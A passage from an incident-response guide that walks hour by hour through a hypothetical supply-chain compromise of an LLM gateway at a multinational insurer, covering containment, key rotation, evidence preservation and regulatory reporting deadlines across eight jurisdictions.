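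The common base is the better design, provided that anything the cities share meets the strictest requirement that applies to any of them. The regional additions would then cover storage locations, transfer clauses, regulators' approvals and incident reports. The eight-country guidance suggests that contracts define separate cloud locations for different data, which would be useful here. If Riyadh needs its own copy of the gateway, it should receive the same updates on the same day as the main one, because attackers will look for a copy that has missed updates.

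### One incident, hour by hour

Suppose the insurer's build pipeline installs a malicious version of the gateway at 09:00 on a Wednesday in mid-October. The pipeline normally waits three days before installing a new version, but an engineer had approved an exception for what looked like an urgent fix. All times below are for Frankfurt, where the person leading the response works.

At **12:00 in Johannesburg**, the insurer learns of the attack when a security company announces that the version is malicious. It is 06:00 in New York and Toronto, 07:00 in São Paulo, 11:00 in London and 13:00 in Riyadh. The response leader starts a written log, using one time zone for every entry, and calls a named person in each office.

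**At 12:10**, the team searches its stored records for the bad version and its hash, and finds seven affected systems: four gateway servers, two build machines and a developer's laptop. *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* describes how the AI software company Comet checked the installation logs of more than 50 code repositories after the March attack on LiteLLM. A list of what each project is supposed to install wouldn't have shown which version each build received.

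**At 12:30**, the team cuts all seven machines off from the network but leaves them switched on so that investigators can copy their memory. This stops the claims assistant in every city, but waiting would be worse because malware like this can keep fetching new instructions. According to TecnoAndroid, the October malware in LiteLLM included a second program that checked a file on GitHub every hour for an address from which to download more code.

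At 12:40, one person copies the gateway's logs, the build records, the cloud account's activity and the model suppliers' usage records to a separate account. This has to happen before anyone rebuilds a machine. The copies need protection too, since gateway logs can contain keys. In March 2026, LiteLLM disclosed a bug that could write customers' keys into its logs in plain text.

**At 12:45**, two others start cancelling and replacing keys from a clean laptop. They begin with the cloud keys, because a thief as fast as LiteLLM's October attacker would start testing those around 13:30. Next come the model suppliers' keys, database passwords and build tokens. NetSPI's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Compromise* adds SSH keys (used to log in to servers), container registry logins and Kubernetes tokens. The team also cancels keys that administrators had typed into the gateway's settings, because Help Net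 Security reports that the October malware tried to read those from the gateway's database.

The October attacker then listed users, roles and access keys in a few victims' cloud accounts. So the team searches the activity records for anything the thief looked up or created after 09:00.

At 13:30, the insurer's assistant restarts on the direct route to the second model supplier. This works only because that route has its own key. A spare copy of a key from the gateway would have stopped working when the team cancelled the original. Riyadh's regulator hasn't approved the second supplier, so staff there handle urgent claims by hand.

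The insurer could also try another gateway, such as any-llm, a rival to LiteLLM. Its developers advertise a two-step migration in *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain*. Even if migrating is that easy, an incident is a bad time to install unfamiliar software and give it new keys.

**At 14:30, the insurer investigates what the thief took.** Network records show a large upload from one gateway server at 09:20. That server's database held recent requests from all seven cities, some with medical reports attached. The insurer now has good reason to believe that the thief stole personal data.

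**At 15:00**, the response leader and each office's legal contact classify the incident as major under DORA, material under the South African financial standard, and reportable in New York. The table shows when each reporting period started and when the first report is due, in local time, assuming the Toronto office is federally regulated.

| City and rule | What starts the clock | Clock starts | First report due |
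|---|---|---|---|
| Frankfurt, DORA | Classifying the incident as major | Wednesday 15:00 | Wednesday 19:00 |
| Toronto, OSFI | Learning of a serious incident | Wednesday 06:00 | Thursday 06:00 |
| Johannesburg, financial standard | Classifying the incident as material | Wednesday 15:00 | Thursday 15:00 |
| London, UK GDPR | Becoming aware of the personal data breach | Wednesday 13:30 | Saturday 13:30 |
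| Frankfurt, GDPR | Becoming aware of the personal data breach | Wednesday 14:30 | Saturday 14:30 |
| Riyadh, privacy law | Becoming aware of the personal data breach | Wednesday 15:30 | Saturday 15:30 |
| New York, Part 500 | Determining that the incident is reportable | Wednesday 09:00 | Saturday 09:00 |
| São Paulo, LGPD | Learning that the incident puts personal data at risk | Wednesday 09:30 | End of Monday |

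A regulator might argue that the insurer was aware of the personal data breach at noon, when it learned that the gateway was malicious. The insurer should therefore count the European and Saudi deadlines from noon, which would bring them forward by only two and a half hours. It should also aim to finish before the weekend, which starts on Friday in Saudi Arabia. Delaying the DORA classification would gain little, because the DORA report is due within 24 hours of awareness anyway.

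Some reporting duties have no fixed deadline in hours, including those to the UK's financial regulators and to the privacy regulators in South Africa and Canada. The insurer's offices in those countries should report as soon as they have the basic facts. The Riyadh office should call the Insurance Authority that afternoon to ask what it requires. If the insurer is listed in the United States and decides on Wednesday that the incident is material, it has until the following Tuesday to tell investors.

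**At 16:00, the team decides which customers to notify.** It uses the copied database to list the claimants whose requests were stored there. If the team can't rule someone out from the records, the insurer should treat that person as affected. Claimants whose medical reports were in the database should be notified first, since stolen health data can do serious harm and can't be changed like a password. Claimants in São Paulo must be notified by the end of Monday. New York residents must be notified within 30 days, but the insurer has no good reason to wait that long.

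At **18:30**, half an hour before the deadline, the insurer sends its first DORA report to the German supervisor. The report separates what the insurer has confirmed from what it suspects, because early accounts of an attack are often wrong, as LiteLLM's were in October. LiteLLM left its early updates online with a warning and published a corrected account two days later. The insurer should likewise keep each version of its reports and send every regulator the same correction when the facts change.
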